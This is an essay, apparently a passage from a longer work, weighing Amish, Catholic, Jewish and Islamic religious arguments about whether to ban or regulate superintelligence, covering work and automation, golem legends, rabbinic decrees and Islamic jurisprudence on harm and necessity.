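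Freedom from drink requires being able to refuse it, but not abstaining forever. Some people show that freedom by stopping after one glass. An alcoholic usually can't, so abstinence is his only safe course. If Francis is right that modern people have no training in the use of power, societies may be closer to the alcoholic, and this is the best argument in these texts for a long refusal of superintelligence. It would justify a permanent refusal only if people could never learn to use power well, and Francis's call for a "bold cultural revolution" assumes that they can.

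The Old Order Amish, a Christian group who live mostly in rural North America, have practised this kind of refusal for more than a century. The sociologist Donald Kraybill described their methods in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989). Each church district, of perhaps thirty families, has its own rules, called the Ordnung. When a new device appears, a few members may try it while their neighbours and ministers watch how it affects family and church life. Baptised members meet twice a year, before communion, to affirm the rules, and may postpone communion if they can't agree.

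Amish decisions about technology are more selective than outsiders expect. Around 1910 the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from their homes, partly because people who could call each other might stop visiting. Later they let several families share one in a shed. Many districts let farmers run machinery from a tractor engine at the barn but require horses in the fields, and some allow batteries but no connection to the public electricity grid. The Amish mostly reject a way of owning or using a machine rather than the machine itself, and they sometimes change their minds.

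The Amish show that a community can treat a practical choice as a choice about its way of life, as Francis recommends. But an Amish district can watch other people use tractors for ten years before it decides whether to allow them, while nobody could watch someone else's superintelligence from a safe distance. Amish church rules also bind only those who accepted them by choosing baptism as adults, whereas a ban on superintelligence would bind everyone.

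An Amish district can decline the telephone without stopping anyone else from using one, but a superintelligence built by a company in California could change life in Lancaster County whatever the Amish had decided. Leo writes that communities must not become "passive recipients of decisions made elsewhere" and must have a part in overseeing the technology. A community could keep its power to decline superintelligence only if others agreed not to build it without that community's consent. This would be a conditional prohibition, with an unusually demanding condition, because a single district could keep it in force by withholding consent. The Amish would be unlikely to campaign for it, because they generally stay out of politics and don't expect outsiders to live by the Ordnung.

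## Human work and full automation

Amish farmers who plough with horses know a tractor would be quicker, but they keep the horses partly because a farm that needs many hands gives everyone in the family something to do. Popes have not asked farmers to give up tractors, but since the nineteenth century they have taught that work matters for its effect on the worker as well as for what it produces. A machine that could do everyone's job would be the hardest case yet for this teaching.

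### What work is for

In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), Leo XIII argued that labour is both personal and necessary. It is personal because a man's strength belongs to him, and necessary because he can't live without what he earns. If it were only personal, he could agree to any wage. Because it is also necessary, an employer who pays him too little to live on wrongs him, even if he accepted the terms.

Karol Wojtyła, the future John Paul II, broke stone in a quarry and worked in a chemical plant during the German occupation of Poland. His encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (John Paul II, 1981), written for the ninetieth anniversary of Leo's, distinguishes two senses of work. In the objective sense, work is what people produce and the technology they use to produce it. In the subjective sense, it is the activity of a person, who changes by doing it. A baker's loaves and oven are part of work in the objective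 sense, while the patience he has learned from getting up at three in the morning is part of work in the subjective sense.

John Paul puts the subjective sense of work first. He holds that work has value mainly because a person does it, whatever the task, and points out that Jesus spent most of his years at a carpenter's bench. He concludes that work is "for man" and not man "for work". Through work, he says, people become "more a human being", support their families and add to what their nation will hand on. He ties work to God's command in Genesis to subdue the earth, which makes it part of the image of God understood as a role.

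He saw technology as the worker's ally, making work easier and more productive, but thought it can become "almost his enemy" when it takes away his job, responsibility or satisfaction in the task. In 1981 he wrote that automation and other economic changes might put millions of skilled people out of work for a time, or require them to retrain, but could also bring hope to millions of others who lived in shameful poverty.

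The Vatican document *Antiqua et Nova* applies this to AI in paragraphs 66 to 70. It accepts that AI may create jobs and free people for more inventive tasks, but reports that AI often makes workers keep pace with machines, puts them under automated surveillance and reduces their skills. It warns that human labour may lose its economic value altogether as AI grows more powerful, and calls this the logical result of the technocratic paradigm. Quoting Francis, it says that "the goal should not be that technological progress increasingly replaces human work".

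Leo XIV discusses employment in paragraphs 148 to 156 of *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that protecting employment must remain the "general rule" and that income support cannot be the sole response when people lose their jobs. This wording allows for exceptions to the rule and for income support as part of the response. An essayist for Catholic Stand complains that the pope never properly explains why jobs matter so much. Leo says elsewhere in the encyclical that people find themselves by giving themselves to others, but he does not connect this with work. The essayist thinks this gap is serious when people are proposing a universal basic income. John Paul's account of the worker would fill the gap.

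### From "could" to "would"

An opponent of superintelligence can put these texts together as follows.

1. Work is a normal path of human development.
2. Superintelligence could do all economically valuable work better and more cheaply than people.
3. If it could, it would, because employers would choose it over people.
4. Most people would then lose that path of development.
5. People should not build something that would close such a path to most of humanity.
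6. Therefore people should not build superintelligence.

The second premise is about output, not work in John Paul II's sense, in which only persons can work. The definition of superintelligence covers only cognitive tasks, so the system would need robots to lay bricks, and a machine that is better than a bricklayer may still cost more. Even if machines were better at everything, people might keep some jobs. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him because her time is worth more in court, and the owners of scarce machines might leave some tasks to people for the same reason. But those tasks might not pay enough to live on. Horses could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1920, but over that period the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million to about 3 million.

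A few occupations would survive because customers want a human being. Chess players still earn prize money although phone software can beat them, and Catholics believe that only a priest can absolve them of their sins. But nobody expects such jobs to employ everyone. The premise of full automation is a forecast about engineering and prices, and John Paul says that it is not for the Church to analyse such changes scientifically. Employment figures from 2026 can't show whether the forecast is right, because they reflect the effects of much weaker systems.

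The third premise is that a superintelligence that could do people's jobs would do them, which depends on whom or what employers choose to hire. A firm that keeps its accountants after its rivals have replaced theirs will have higher costs and will eventually lose customers. Mass unemployment could therefore happen without anyone wanting it. But governments can change what employers decide. They could tax machines and subsidise wages until people are cheaper to employ, require judges and teachers to be human, or shorten the working week to share out the remaining jobs. They could also allow a superintelligence to search for new medicines but forbid its owner to sell its services as labour.

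Laws of this kind have precedent. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949 and kept the ban for decades after most other states let drivers fill their own tanks. The official reason was safety, but the law also kept thousands of attendants employed.

Such jobs may not do what John Paul wants work to do. Dostoevsky, who spent four years in a Siberian prison camp, wrote that useless work, such as moving a heap of earth back and forth, would crush a man completely. Work helps the person who does it partly because somebody else needs the result, so the subjective sense of work depends on the objective sense more than John Paul admits. An accountant whose ledgers a machine has already checked would soon know that his work was useless. A nurse might still be needed, because a frightened patient may want a person to sit with her even if a machine gives the injections.

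### A country without jobs

Suppose machines do all the paid work in some country, and every household receives more than enough income to meet its needs. A fifty-year-old woman there used to drive a bus. Her nineteen-year-old daughter has never had a job and doesn't expect one.

Leo XIII's complaint about wages would not apply here, because the mother no longer has to sell her labour to live and so no employer can force bad terms on her. John Paul II holds that society has a duty to support people without work, because everyone has a right to life and the goods of the earth are for everyone. This country fulfils that duty better than any real one. But John Paul II also says that unemployment "in all cases is an evil", and finds it especially painful when young people have prepared for work and want to take responsibility for their community but cannot find a job.

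Nobody depends on the daughter, whereas forty people were late when her mother overslept. People often become reliable because others rely on them, and even those who would never volunteer learn reliability from a paid job. John Paul also describes each person as the heir to the work of earlier generations, with a duty to those who come next; though the daughter has inherited a great deal, nobody needs her to add to it.

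Some evidence suggests that losing work harms people in this way. In the early 1930s the social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The unemployed had more time to read, and the library had stopped charging, yet it lent about half as many books as before. But the villagers were also very poor, unlike anyone in the country in the example. Swedish winners of large lottery prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, according to a 2020 paper by the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini. Most lottery winners keep working, though, and they live among people who work. Nobody has studied a whole nation with a comfortable income and no jobs.

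The popes would also worry about power. Leo XIII told employers and workers to live in harmony because "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital". In the automated country, capital could do without labour. The bus drivers could once strike, but a household that lives on a monthly payment has no labour to withhold. State ownership of the machines would not solve this because, as John Paul says of collectivist economies, the officials who manage public property can claim a monopoly over it and violate basic rights.

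John Paul prefers an arrangement in which each person can consider himself a part-owner of "the great workbench", and Leo XIII wanted the law to help as many people as possible to become owners. For the mother and daughter, this suggests voting shares in the machines, which no government could cancel. They would have a good claim to these shares, because John Paul regards all capital as the product of generations of labour, and AI systems learn from what millions of people have written and made. The monthly payment would then be income from an inheritance rather than a favour. But owning the shares might still leave them with nothing to do.

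### Housework, monks and Adam's curse

The mother might answer that she has plenty to do because she is nursing her sick father. John Paul II would agree that this is work. He counts every manual or intellectual activity that deserves the name, and he mentions women who bear the burden of a home and children, sometimes without proper recognition even from their own families. He also proposes grants to mothers who look after their families full time, so a pope has already recommended paying people who have no employer. The daughter could use her income to learn Greek or make furniture.

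Defenders of the argument will reply that a person can abandon a hobby as soon as it becomes difficult, and that a superintelligence with a robot body might nurse the grandfather better. Monks show that these problems can be overcome. Saint Benedict's sixth-century Rule calls idleness the enemy of the soul and sets hours for manual labour and reading as well as prayer. A Benedictine monastery could carry on almost as before in the automated country, and the brothers would mend their own roof even though a robot would do it better. But they have an abbot and a bell to get them out of bed, while most people would have to find that discipline for themselves, and many would fail. The fourth premise is therefore too strong, since full automation would make the path harder to find but would not close it.

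Genesis 3 raises a different difficulty, because God's words to Adam about thorns and sweat make toil a punishment. If toil is a punishment, a machine that ended it would seem to be a mercy. Catholics usually answer that work is older than the curse, since God puts Adam in the garden to till it before anything goes wrong. Leo XIII says that people who had never sinned would still have worked, by free choice and with delight. This answer doesn't help opponents of automation much, because people could still choose to work after full automation, and someone who makes chairs for enjoyment is closer to Adam in the garden than someone who works shifts out of necessity.

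John Paul does find some good in toil itself, because he thinks a Christian who bears it patiently shares in the cross of Christ. But he also praises machines for making work easier. Someone who accepts hardship for himself has no duty to preserve it for others, for example by keeping a dangerous mine open so that miners can be closer to Christ.

Contemplation also ranks above labour in Catholic tradition. In Luke's gospel, Martha is busy serving while her sister Mary sits and listens to Jesus, who tells Martha that Mary has chosen the better part. The Vatican note describes human intelligence as open to the true, the good and the beautiful "beyond any utilitarian purpose". A machine that gave everyone time for this could seem welcome. Leo XIII would answer that Sunday rest is meant to be "hallowed by religion", not idle, and the sabbath commandment also requires six days of labour. Without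 that labour, there would be nothing to rest from. Even so, a Catholic who ranks prayer above employment cannot treat the end of employment as the loss of the highest human good.

The argument does better on the overreach test than the charge of pride does. Most Europeans worked on the land in 1800, and in rich countries only a few people in a hundred do so now. John Paul accepts the disappearance of old kinds of work as normal, provided that it does not bring injustice. A defender can accept all of those changes because the descendants of farm workers found other jobs, while the children of workers replaced by superintelligence will not. This distinguishes superintelligence from the tractor, but it may not distinguish it from a large number of narrower machines, one of which drives buses while another keeps accounts. Together they could eliminate all the jobs in a country even if none of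 them outperformed people at everything, and a ban on superintelligence would not stop them.

### Sharing the income or protecting the jobs

These texts support a duty to redistribute. Anyone who builds machines that take people's livelihoods owes those people support, and probably a share in ownership. Leo XIV denies that this is enough, and the daughter's situation shows why he is right, since more money would not help her.

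They support limits on deployment almost as clearly. In the most useful passage, on disabled people, John Paul II calls it "radically unworthy of man" to admit to work only those who are fully functional, and says that a disabled worker's dignity should count for more than economic advantage. He asks governments, businesses and disabled people themselves to find or create suitable jobs, some of them in protected workplaces, but he doesn't ask employers to dismiss their most efficient staff to make room. Everyone would be less productive than a superintelligence, so a government that followed this advice after one arrived would reserve work that people can do well and that others want from them, such as teaching, nursing and judging.

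The case for a ban on building superintelligence is weaker. The popes object to what machines do to workers, which depends on how employers use them, so the objection does not apply to building superintelligence in itself. A superintelligence used only to look for a malaria vaccine might replace some biologists but not bus drivers. Even if superintelligence were safe and everyone shared its benefits fairly, the objection would apply to a country where it had eliminated jobs, but not to a neighbouring country that had the same machine and kept it out of most workplaces.

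The neighbouring country might not be able to keep its limits, though. Its exporters would compete with firms that employed nobody, and voters would see cheaper goods across the border. If governments dropped their limits one after another, the only effective time to protect employment would be before anyone had built a superintelligence. John Paul similarly wanted governments to make treaties about employment because no country controls its labour market alone. A believer who shares his view of work could reasonably support a prohibition that lasts until such a treaty exists and governments have shown that they will keep it. Inspectors could at least detect many violations easily, because no government could replace its bus drivers and teachers in secret.

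## The golem and Jewish law

A golem is a humanlike creature that people make from earth and bring to life with sacred words. In a Prague legend that Leopold Weisel published in 1847, a golem did chores and needed neither food nor wages, but one Friday evening he began tearing down houses. Modern writers often use the golem as a warning about AI. Golems play only a small part in Jewish thought, according to The New Atlantis' *The Golem and the Limits of Artifice*, but rabbis have discussed their legal status, and older stories describe making an artificial person much more calmly than Weisel's does.

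### Rava's silent man

The oldest of these stories is in the Babylonian Talmud, the record of rabbinic argument completed in about the sixth century. In tractate Sanhedrin (65b), the fourth-century rabbi Rava says that the righteous could create a world if they wished, and that only sin separates them from God. He makes a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. Zeira speaks to the man, gets no answer, and tells him to return to his dust. In the same passage, two other rabbis study the Book of Creation every Sabbath eve, make a calf and eat it.

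It isn't clear whether Zeira disapproves. In The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), he tells the man that "one of our colleagues" created him. The American Conservative rabbi Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, thinks the Aramaic word for "colleagues" alludes to a biblical term for casting spells, which the Bible forbids. But nobody in the passage criticises Rava. Two folios later another rabbi, Abaye, sorts magical acts into those punishable by death, those forbidden without that penalty, and those anyone may do. His example of a permitted act is making the calf.

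Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin*, reads the story as mocking human fantasies of omnipotence, since Rava's man can't talk and the next experiment produces only a meal. The Orthodox rabbi Ben-Chaim, in *Talmudic Metaphors*, takes it as a metaphor because he holds that only God creates. Both readings limit what people can do, but neither gives a reason to forbid them from trying.

### The golem who asked to be undone

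The *Sefer Yetzirah*, or Book of Creation, describes how God made everything by combining the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Medieval mystics in Germany and France treated it as a manual for making a golem. According to the texts in Sefaria's *What is a Golem?*, Eleazar of Worms, who died in 1238, told his readers to study the book with a partner for three years, knead fresh mountain soil in running water, and circle the figure while rapidly reciting 231 pairs of letters. In some accounts, walking the other way and reversing the letters returned the golem to the ground.

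Gershom Scholem, who founded the modern academic study of Jewish mysticism, found no early source that gives a golem a practical use. His encyclopedia entry, included in Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, describes the rite as an ecstatic experience at the end of a course of study. Idel, in *Golem*, the most comprehensive study of the subject, stresses status instead, arguing that the power to make a golem set a learned elite apart from other Jews. Neither motive is much like a company's. The mystics undid their golems almost at once, whereas nobody would spend billions on a superintelligence just to switch it off immediately. They also expected to bear the risk themselves. The thirteenth-century mystic Abraham Abulafia warned that a man who mispronounced a letter might damage the matching part of his own body.

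One story from about this time comes closer to an argument for never making a golem. The prophet Jeremiah and his son Sira study the *Sefer Yetzirah* for three years and create a man with the Hebrew for "The Lord God is truth" on his forehead. The man uses a knife to scrape away the first letter of *emet*, "truth", which leaves *met*, "dead", so the inscription now reads "The Lord God is dead". Jeremiah tears his clothes and asks why. The golem answers with a parable about an architect whose two pupils learn his secrets, set up on their own and charge less, until people stop honouring the master. Likewise, he says, people who see that Jeremiah and Sira can make a man will say that there is no God except these two. He tells them to write the letters backwards, and when they do, he turns to dust. Jeremiah concludes that people should study such things to know the Creator's power but should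 not practise them.

This golem has hurt nobody and is obedient enough to explain how to destroy him. Jeremiah's conclusion would therefore apply even to a perfectly safe superintelligence, and he gives no condition under which it would stop applying. But the golem's reason depends on a prediction about what spectators will think, and that prediction might be wrong. For example, surgeons restart stopped hearts, which people once left to God, and their patients do not usually worship them.

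Jeremiah also supports his rule with a verse against learning the abominations of other nations (Deuteronomy 18:9), but a story can't overturn Abaye's earlier ruling that making the calf is permitted. If someone still applied Jeremiah's rule to AI, it would allow a theory of intelligence but forbid building the machine. That distinction would be hard to maintain because AI researchers learn mainly by building systems and testing them.

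### Chelm and Prague

Golems became dangerous in later stories. Descendants of Elijah, the rabbi of Chelm in Poland (died 1583), told how his golem kept growing until he feared it would destroy the world. He pulled God's name off its forehead and it fell to dust, but it scratched his face in the struggle. In a version that Jakob Grimm published in 1808, a master can no longer reach his golem's forehead, so he orders it to take off his boots. When it bends down, he erases the letter, and the clay falls and crushes him.

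An essay in the Jewish journal Sapir (2023) draws a deeper lesson from Elijah's scratched face. It argues that disaster is present from the start, because making a golem requires the divine name, which nobody can control. If the same were true of superintelligence, no safety research could succeed and the ban would have to be permanent. But engineers don't use the divine name, so applying the argument to machines requires some other ingredient that makes them both useful and uncontrollable. Intelligence is the obvious candidate. Whether it has this effect is a question for computer scientists.

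Weisel's hero is Judah Loew, a famous rabbi of Prague who died in 1609 and is known to Jews as the Maharal. Every Friday he takes the divine name out of the golem's mouth so that it will rest on the Sabbath. One week he forgets, and it runs wild. He can stop it only because the congregation in the oldest synagogue hasn't yet begun the Sabbath, when such work would be forbidden, and afterward he is too frightened to make another.

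Scholem found no basis for this legend in Loew's life or times, and thought storytellers had moved it from Chelm to Prague in the second half of the eighteenth century. Nevins knows of no explicit account of Loew's golem before Weisel's. In 1909 the Polish rabbi Yudel Rosenberg published a book, supposedly from an old manuscript, in which the golem defends Jews against the false charge of murdering Christians for their blood. Some believers still take the question of whether Loew made a golem seriously, and Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, examines six "proofs" that a rabbinic journal offered for it. A late legend can still be wise, but the accident in this one came from a missed routine task, which a timer would have prevented. The story is therefore a better argument for regulating superintelligence than for never building it.

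### A place in the quorum

Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi (d. 1718), a descendant of Elijah of Chelm, asked in the responsum *Chakham Tzvi 93* whether a golem could be one of the ten men whom Jewish law requires for certain prayers. He saw an argument in favour, since the Talmud says that a person who raises an orphan is like a parent to the child, and what the righteous make might likewise count as their offspring. But he reasoned that Zeira would not have turned Rava's man to dust if the creature could have been useful in a quorum.

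In Ashkenazi's view, Zeira had not committed murder either. Genesis 9:6 forbids shedding "the blood of a human", and the next Hebrew word can mean "by a human" or "in a human". Ashkenazi read it as "in a human" and concluded that the prohibition protects only someone formed inside a human being. His son Jacob Emden also saw no offence in killing the golem, but because it lacked understanding. He called it an animal in human shape.

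Both men discussed their ancestor's golem without suggesting that he had been wrong to make it. Their answers also remove one objection to superintelligence, that its owners would be enslaving a being with dignity. They would allow engineers to destroy a dangerous system without guilt, provided that the engineers were still able to do so.

Emden's reasoning holds up less well today than his father's, because he relied on the golem's failure to understand and reply, and many people now talk to chatbots every day. Nevins (2023) asked whether machines that produce reasonable speech could also claim to be persons. Ashkenazi's test still excludes every machine, because none has a mother. But on its own it would also exclude a baby who developed entirely in an artificial womb, and it is hard to imagine a rabbi permitting anyone to kill her. If a machine might be a person, its owners could neither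 use it freely nor destroy it, which would be a reason not to make it until somebody knew whether it would be one.

### From clay to computers

In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), the mathematician Norbert Wiener called the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He mainly feared that a machine would carry out a badly worded order literally, as in the horror story "The Monkey's Paw", where a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Better instructions, or a person who could intervene in time, would address that fear.

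A year later Scholem gave a speech at the dedication of a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Rehovot, Israel. He named Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann as Rabbi Loew's spiritual descendants, and said the old golem was made with the twenty-two letters of the Hebrew alphabet and the new one with only 0 and 1. He ended by telling the new golem to "develop peacefully and don't destroy the world". In 1966 Azriel Rosenfeld, an Orthodox rabbi and a pioneer of computer vision, asked what thinking machines would mean for Judaism in an article called "Religion and the Robot". Byron Sherwin, a Conservative rabbi, wrote two books on the golem. Nevins reports that Sherwin considered the old discussions an important model for understanding the religious meaning of technology.

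A columnist complained in *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (The Jewish Link, 2025) that Jewish discussion of AI often begins and ends with the golem's legal status, though he thought the analogy pointed to something deeper. *Cooking the Books* (Redfield, 2011), a paper on biotechnology, separates the ancient sources from the popular modern golem. The distinction matters because people who cite "the golem" as a Jewish warning against AI usually mean the Prague legend, while the legal authority belongs to the older, less alarming texts.

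Nevins's responsum is a detailed attempt to derive a ruling from those texts. The law committee of the Conservative movement approved it in June 2019 by eighteen votes to none. He concludes that machines may help people perform religious duties but do not become persons or Jews, that their value "can be vast", and that only human beings have the right to make decisions about life and death. He wants weapons that attack people without human direction banned. His rule about life and death has no time limit, so a superintelligence could never make such decisions, however good its record. But the rule restricts only the machine's authority, so it does not limit how capable the machine may be. In a footnote he recalls a Talmudic explanation of one of God's names, that God told the growing world "Enough!", and suggests that the hardest task with AI may be restraining it rather than creating it.

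### Fences and parapets

A rabbi who wanted to forbid superintelligence would find more help in Jewish law's general rules about danger than in golem stories. One tool is the protective decree, or *gezerah*, by which a rabbinic court forbids something harmless in case it leads people into something forbidden. The ancient rabbis banned playing musical instruments on the Sabbath, for example, because a musician might repair one. The Talmud says a court should not impose a decree that most of the community can't bear, and a modern decree would bind only the communities that accepted it.

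Decrees can also turn "not yet" into "never". The Mishnah says that a later court can cancel an earlier court's decision only if it is greater in wisdom and number, and on this principle some decrees have remained in force after the reasons for them disappeared. A ban that began as a precaution could therefore become permanent because no later court felt entitled to lift it. But some decrees do lapse. The rabbis once forbade people to drink water that had stood uncovered, in case a snake had left venom in it, yet Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code, the *Shulhan Arukh*, permits it where snakes are no longer common. Anyone drafting a decree against superintelligence would need to say whether it lapses once the danger has passed.

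The duty to guard life is broader. Deuteronomy 22:8 tells anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, and Maimonides extended this to every hazard that might kill someone. The verse lets people go on building, so it is a model for regulating superintelligence. The Talmud forbids people to keep a vicious dog or a rickety ladder at home, and an opponent would say that superintelligence belongs with these. But the Mishnah lets people keep a dog if it is on a chain, so a ban on this ground would last only until someone could control superintelligence well enough.

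The duty to guard life may also count in favour of building superintelligence, since saving a life overrides almost every commandment and a superintelligence might cure diseases. Ezekiel Landau, chief rabbi of Prague in the eighteenth century, limited this kind of argument. He refused to allow an autopsy that might help doctors treat future patients, and required an existing patient who stood to benefit. His reasoning doesn't show that Jewish law forbids superintelligence, but if the law did forbid it, his reasoning would make it hard to override the ban for cures that nobody has yet found.

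The Orthodox scholar Aharon Lichtenstein, who died in 2015, asked for new rabbinic legislation about technology. He worried that advanced systems let people cause terrible damage too indirectly to be liable under the traditional rules, and he wrote, in Nevins's translation, that "the need is apparent, the [rabbinic] authority exists". Closing that gap would be another form of regulation, since it would make builders pay for harm.

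### Bread and wheat

The belief that God left creation for people to finish weighs against all these restraints. In a rabbinic story, the Roman governor Turnus Rufus asks Rabbi Akiva why, if God wants boys circumcised, they are not born that way. Akiva replies by asking why a baby is born with a cord that its mother must cut. He also compares wheat, which grows by itself, with what people make from it. Hidabroot, an Israeli religious website, summarises a comment by the Maharal (Rabbi Loew) that human action guided by intellect ranks above nature. The historical Rabbi Loew therefore defended human invention, though later storytellers credited him with making the runaway golem.

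Other texts limit the partnership. In one midrash, God makes Adam's body early but leaves him as a lifeless golem until everything else is finished, so that nobody can say Adam helped with the creation. In an eleventh- or twelfth-century commentary, Abraham is struggling with the *Sefer Yetzirah* when a heavenly voice asks whether he is trying to make himself God's equal. The voice then tells him to find a study partner, and after three years the two know how to create a world. As in the rabbinic stories about Babel, the fault is rivalry with God, not making things.

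The Maharal's comment supports building machines that people direct, including very clever ones, but it doesn't support handing full control to a superintelligence. A baker improves on wheat because his own intellect guides the work. If a machine did all the guiding, the result would no longer be human action in the sense that the Maharal praised.

### Rabbinic rulings since 2023

The strictest rabbinic statements about AI come from Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) leaders and concern its use. In 2023, seventeen New York rabbis, most of them from the Hasidic community of Skver, signed a proclamation against AI that named OpenAI's products, according to Ynetnews' *NY rabbis sign statement against AI calling it 'abomination'*. They compared AI to the unfiltered internet. In Shtetl's *Skver Bans Artificial Intelligence*, a rabbi's secretary said the matter affected only the community's own village of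 New Square. That June, twenty-five prominent Haredi rabbis banned chatbots as a source of heresy, according to Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia*.

The campaign has since grown. Louis Keene reported that on 4 January 2026 the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen religious academies met in Lakewood, New Jersey, where they planned a communal fast and discussed how to ban AI by text message. In February, senior rabbis of the Gur dynasty called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and forbade any interaction with it, according to Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). A few months later Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of Satmar, said that people who use AI are "descending directly into hell", as Tikvah's *In Lebanon, Did the U.S. Blink First, or Iran?* (2026) reported. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton,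 2026) describes AI spreading through Haredi society in Israel despite the warnings.

None of these rulings forbids building superintelligence, and neither does Nevins's. (Christian and Jewish leaders issued a joint statement on AI in October 2025, but it isn't a ruling of Jewish law.) A follower of Gur who obeyed his rabbis could hardly work for an AI company, since he would have to interact with its systems, but the same rule also bars him from asking a chatbot for a recipe. The rabbis fear what their followers will read, and even a mediocre chatbot can spread heresy, so their reasons would apply just as much if nobody ever built anything smarter than the systems of 2023.

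Some Orthodox rabbis reject the alarm altogether. The Israeli rabbi Abraham, in *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, argues that resistance in principle to AI often comes from phobia rather than Jewish law, and he would even rely on a sufficiently expert program for legal decisions. In Mosaic's *Why a Group of Rabbis Banned ChatGPT* (2024), Jacob J. Schacter sympathises with the 2023 ban but prefers to control how people use technology, partly because humanity has "never proven able to choose not to create something" within its power. The moratorium on gene-splicing research is at least a partial counterexample. Marcus, in *The Power and Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a Reconstructionist Jewish website, remembers hearing about it as a student in 1975. Scientists had halted their own research in the summer of 1974, and they resumed most experiments once they agreed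 on safety rules, so the moratorium is a precedent for delaying research rather than giving it up.

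## Islamic law and the prohibition of a technology

Islamic jurisprudence, or fiqh, classes human acts as required, recommended, permitted, discouraged or forbidden. Jurists generally presume that a new worldly activity is permitted until they find evidence against it, and this presumption applies to building superintelligence. Opponents therefore have to make the case for a ban before the builders have to defend their work.

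*The use of artificial intelligence in the creation of electronic Mushafs* is a fatwa on digital copies of the Quran from Dar Al-Ifta, Egypt's official fatwa authority. Its muftis base the presumption that new activities are permitted on the Quran's statement that God created everything on earth for human beings (2:29). They hold that religious law applies to what people do and why they do it, not to things in themselves. A jurist could therefore give different answers about building a superintelligence, selling it and obeying it. The muftis say the presumption no longer holds if the new activity harms others, infringes their rights, lacks legal safeguards or involves excess.

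Scholars have sometimes condemned a technology too early. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some influential scholars in the Middle East took the first radios for sorcery because they heard voices without bodies. King Abdulaziz of Saudi Arabia had reciters in Mecca read the Quran over the air while the scholars listened in Riyadh, more than 500 miles away, which helped persuade them. A demonstration could settle that dispute because the scholars had misunderstood how radio worked, but nobody could safely settle the dispute about superintelligence that way.

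### Harm, likelihood and necessity

The Prophet Muhammad said that there should be "no harm and no reciprocating harm", which jurists take to mean that nobody may injure another person, first or in return. Under one of the maxims they derived from this, an individual may have to bear a private harm to prevent a public one. The standard example is an incompetent doctor whom the state stops from practising. By the same reasoning, a government could make a company's shareholders bear the cost of a ban on building superintelligence.

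Jurists also hold that preventing harm comes before securing benefit. Taken literally, this would forbid surgery, so they usually apply it when the harm is at least as great as the benefit. AbuTaleb and colleagues cite a Quranic verse (2:219) in which God says that wine and gambling bring people some benefit but that the sin in them is greater.

A jurist may forbid a harmless act because it leads to a harmful one, which is called blocking the means. Al-Shatibi, a jurist in fourteenth-century Granada, sorted such acts by how likely the harm was. A man may not dig a well just behind a door in the dark, because someone is sure to fall in, but he may dig one where people hardly ever fall. Selling grapes to a winemaker usually leads to wine, so al-Shatibi treated the sale much like an act that is certain to cause harm. Jurists disagreed about acts that lead to harm often, but not in most cases,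 such as credit sales that can disguise a loan at interest. Malik ibn Anas, who founded one of the four Sunni schools of law, forbade these sales, and al-Shafi'i, who founded another, allowed them.

If experts thought superintelligence had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, its likelihood of harm alone would place it with the disputed sales. But a bad credit sale only costs somebody money. Jurists would probably not let a cook serve a dish that had a one in ten chance of being poisonous, so they would have to consider the severity of a harm as well as its likelihood.

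Necessity can lift a prohibition. A starving Muslim may eat pork (2:173), but only as much as he needs, and he may not take food from someone else who is starving. Developers who say they must build a dangerous machine before a rival does are appealing to necessity. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) set a high standard for such appeals. He imagined an enemy army advancing behind Muslim prisoners, and allowed the defenders to shoot only if the interest at stake was vital, certain and universal, as when the army would otherwise kill everyone, prisoners included. He did not allow passengers in a sinking boat to throw one man overboard, because they would be saving only themselves, not the whole community. *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms* (Elmahjub and Qadir, 2023) compares Islamic and Western approaches to a similar modern problem. A company in a race could hardly claim certainty,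 since its own machine might cause the catastrophe.

Al-Ghazali also gave the classic list of the maqasid, the purposes of Islamic law: to protect religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Jurists use them to decide which benefits and harms matter most. Ezieddin Elmahjub, a legal scholar in Qatar, argued in a separate 2023 article that Muslims could assess AI through the related idea of *maslaha*, or public interest.

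### The question worked twice

The table applies these steps to building superintelligence, first with a serious chance of catastrophe and then in the safe case.

| Step | Serious chance of catastrophe | The safe case |
|---|---|---|
| New things are presumed permitted | Permitted, unless opponents can show the danger | Permitted |
| No harm | The builders expose other people to a grave risk | The builders harm nobody |
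| Preventing harm before securing benefit | Avoiding the catastrophe outweighs the hoped-for cures | The benefits count in full |
| Blocking the means | Research that leads directly to the machine may also be forbidden | There is nothing to block |
| Necessity and public interest | A race is a weak excuse, because it answers one danger with another | The public interest favours building |
| The five purposes | All five are at risk, since they depend on people being alive | The machine could protect life and property, but may affect religion and intellect |
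| Likely ruling | Forbidden while the danger lasts | Permitted, and perhaps required |

The first step is the same in both columns, but the ruling changes, and could change greatly, once the jurist considers harm. Al-Ghazali counted medicine as a communal duty, which falls on the whole community until enough people perform it. Jurists also hold that anything necessary to perform a duty is itself a duty. If a safe superintelligence were the only way to cure a terrible disease, a jurist could conclude that some Muslims ought to help build it.

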